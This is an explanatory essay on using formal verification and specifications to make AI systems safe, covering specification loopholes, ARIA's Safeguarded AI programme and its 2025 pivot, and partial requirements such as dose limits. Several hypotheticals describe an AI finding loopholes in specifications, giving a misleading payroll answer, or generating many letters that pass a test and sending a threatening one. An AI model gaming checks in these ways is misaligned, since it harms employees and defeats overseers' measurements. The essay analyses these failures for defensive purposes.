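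Even Quinn Dougherty, who supports formal methods, rejects trying to write human values, or even most of mechanical engineering, as a specification. He expects any such specification to contain loopholes that a capable AI would find. He treats proof as one of several layers of defence, which blocks attacks on the code while other layers deal with other attacks. Dougherty reports that Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between specifications and the world than fully embrace this layered approach. For requirements like the three above, Dougherty's position is stronger, because nobody has produced even a candidate definition that holds up against simple examples.

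### How much of a system to specify

Even ordinary software has requirements that nobody wrote down. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on using proof to protect software against AI-enabled hacking, warns against paying to have AI replace popular open-source programs wholesale with verified versions. Many of these programs' requirements are recorded only in old emails and bug reports, if at all, so an AI that reads the code may not know which behaviour is intended.

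Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on verified systems, replied that this will matter less in the long run. His example is the control software for one process in a nuclear plant, written decades ago by engineers whose expertise is no longer available. Recovering the requirements for that one program would be risky. He expects AI to redesign the whole plant instead, which has the simpler purpose of producing electricity safely.

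This would work for requirements inside the plant. If a proof covers the whole plant, a mistake in the specification of one valve either prevents the proof or does no harm to the final result. Nobody had to check the intermediate theorems in the Fermat project for the same reason. But "safely" is part of the outermost specification, where no larger proof will reveal a mistake. Regulators would have to turn "safely" into limits on temperature, pressure and radiation.

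Another commenter thought the essay exaggerated the difficulty, because some large systems have simple boundaries. Few people could specify all of Linux, but "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside it" takes one line to state. The details of Linux then matter only where they affect whether that property holds.

### ARIA changes direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the best-known attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

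In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the scheme. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway. When applications were about to close, he already thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of them, and he quickly agreed when a colleague suggested stopping.

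Ammann reports that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and has started with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure.

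Neither says that world models have failed, and the programme still funds research on combining physical, random and learned components in one model. But its first applications are now in software, where people already know how to write many of the requirements. Ammann treats the later move into energy, transport and medical devices as dependent on the tools maturing, and the programme ends in 2027.

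Others have also concentrated on infrastructure. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving asked experts in formal methods whether those methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The question concerns ordinary software and hardware, so someone could answer yes while doubting that anyone will ever define deception.

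### What partial formalization can win

A formal requirement can be useful without capturing everything people want, sometimes because it states a necessary condition. Nobody can fully specify what it means for a painkiller pump not to harm a patient, but a doctor can say that more than 4 milligrams in any hour would be dangerous for a particular patient. If the pump may deliver up to 5% more than the software commands, the software must never command more than 4/1.05, or about 3.8 milligrams, in any hour. Engineers can prove that the software stays within this limit for every sequence of button presses and every suggestion from an AI model. If the 5% figure is right, the patient will not get more than 4 milligrams in any hour from the pump, but could still get too little or the wrong drug.

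Limits on physical quantities such as speed, temperature, pressure and dose work well because these quantities have units and instruments can measure them. Engineers can then compare the world model's predictions with readings from the real machine.

In other cases the formal requirement is stricter than the aim. The list of approved DNA sequences, for example, blocks many harmless sequences along with the dangerous ones. If the board has judged correctly, everything on the list is safe, but the system is less useful.

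Restricting the domain can make an informal requirement exact. Nobody can define deception in general, but the company can allow its payroll agent to send the message "everyone has been paid" only if the set of current employees equals the set of people whose payments the bank has confirmed. If the agent has to use this message to answer the manager's question, the rule blocks the misleading answer about 212 payments. The company would need a separate rule for each other message it wanted to protect, and none of these rules would cover free conversation.

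Finding the right rules for a real industry takes talking to many people. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes how a team working on the supply of medicines interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of its processes. A supply chain suits this approach because much of what matters, such as stock levels and delivery times, is already a number.

When a requirement is hard to define, developers can write an approximate test and measure how often people disagree with it. Suppose a formal test φ decides whether a letter to an employee is acceptable, and reviewers read 300 letters that pass. If they object to none, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that they would object to fewer than 1% of such letters. If a proof then shows that the agent sends only letters that pass φ, the same 1% limit applies to the agent's letters, as long as they come from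 the same source as the 300.

The PLDI conference programme entry for a June 2026 talk, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, describes work on certifying properties such as the risk of catastrophic conversations. Any such certificate has to specify which conversations to consider and how to recognise a catastrophe, so people need to examine both choices before relying on the certified risk.

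An AI can make the measured figure useless by searching for outputs that pass the test. Suppose 1% of the letters that pass φ are bad, and the agent writes 100 passing letters and sends the one most likely to stop employees complaining. If bad letters, such as threatening ones, are the most likely to stop complaints, the agent will send one whenever the 100 include one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reviewers therefore need to sample the letters the agent actually chooses to send, and take a new sample whenever the company changes the model or its instructions.
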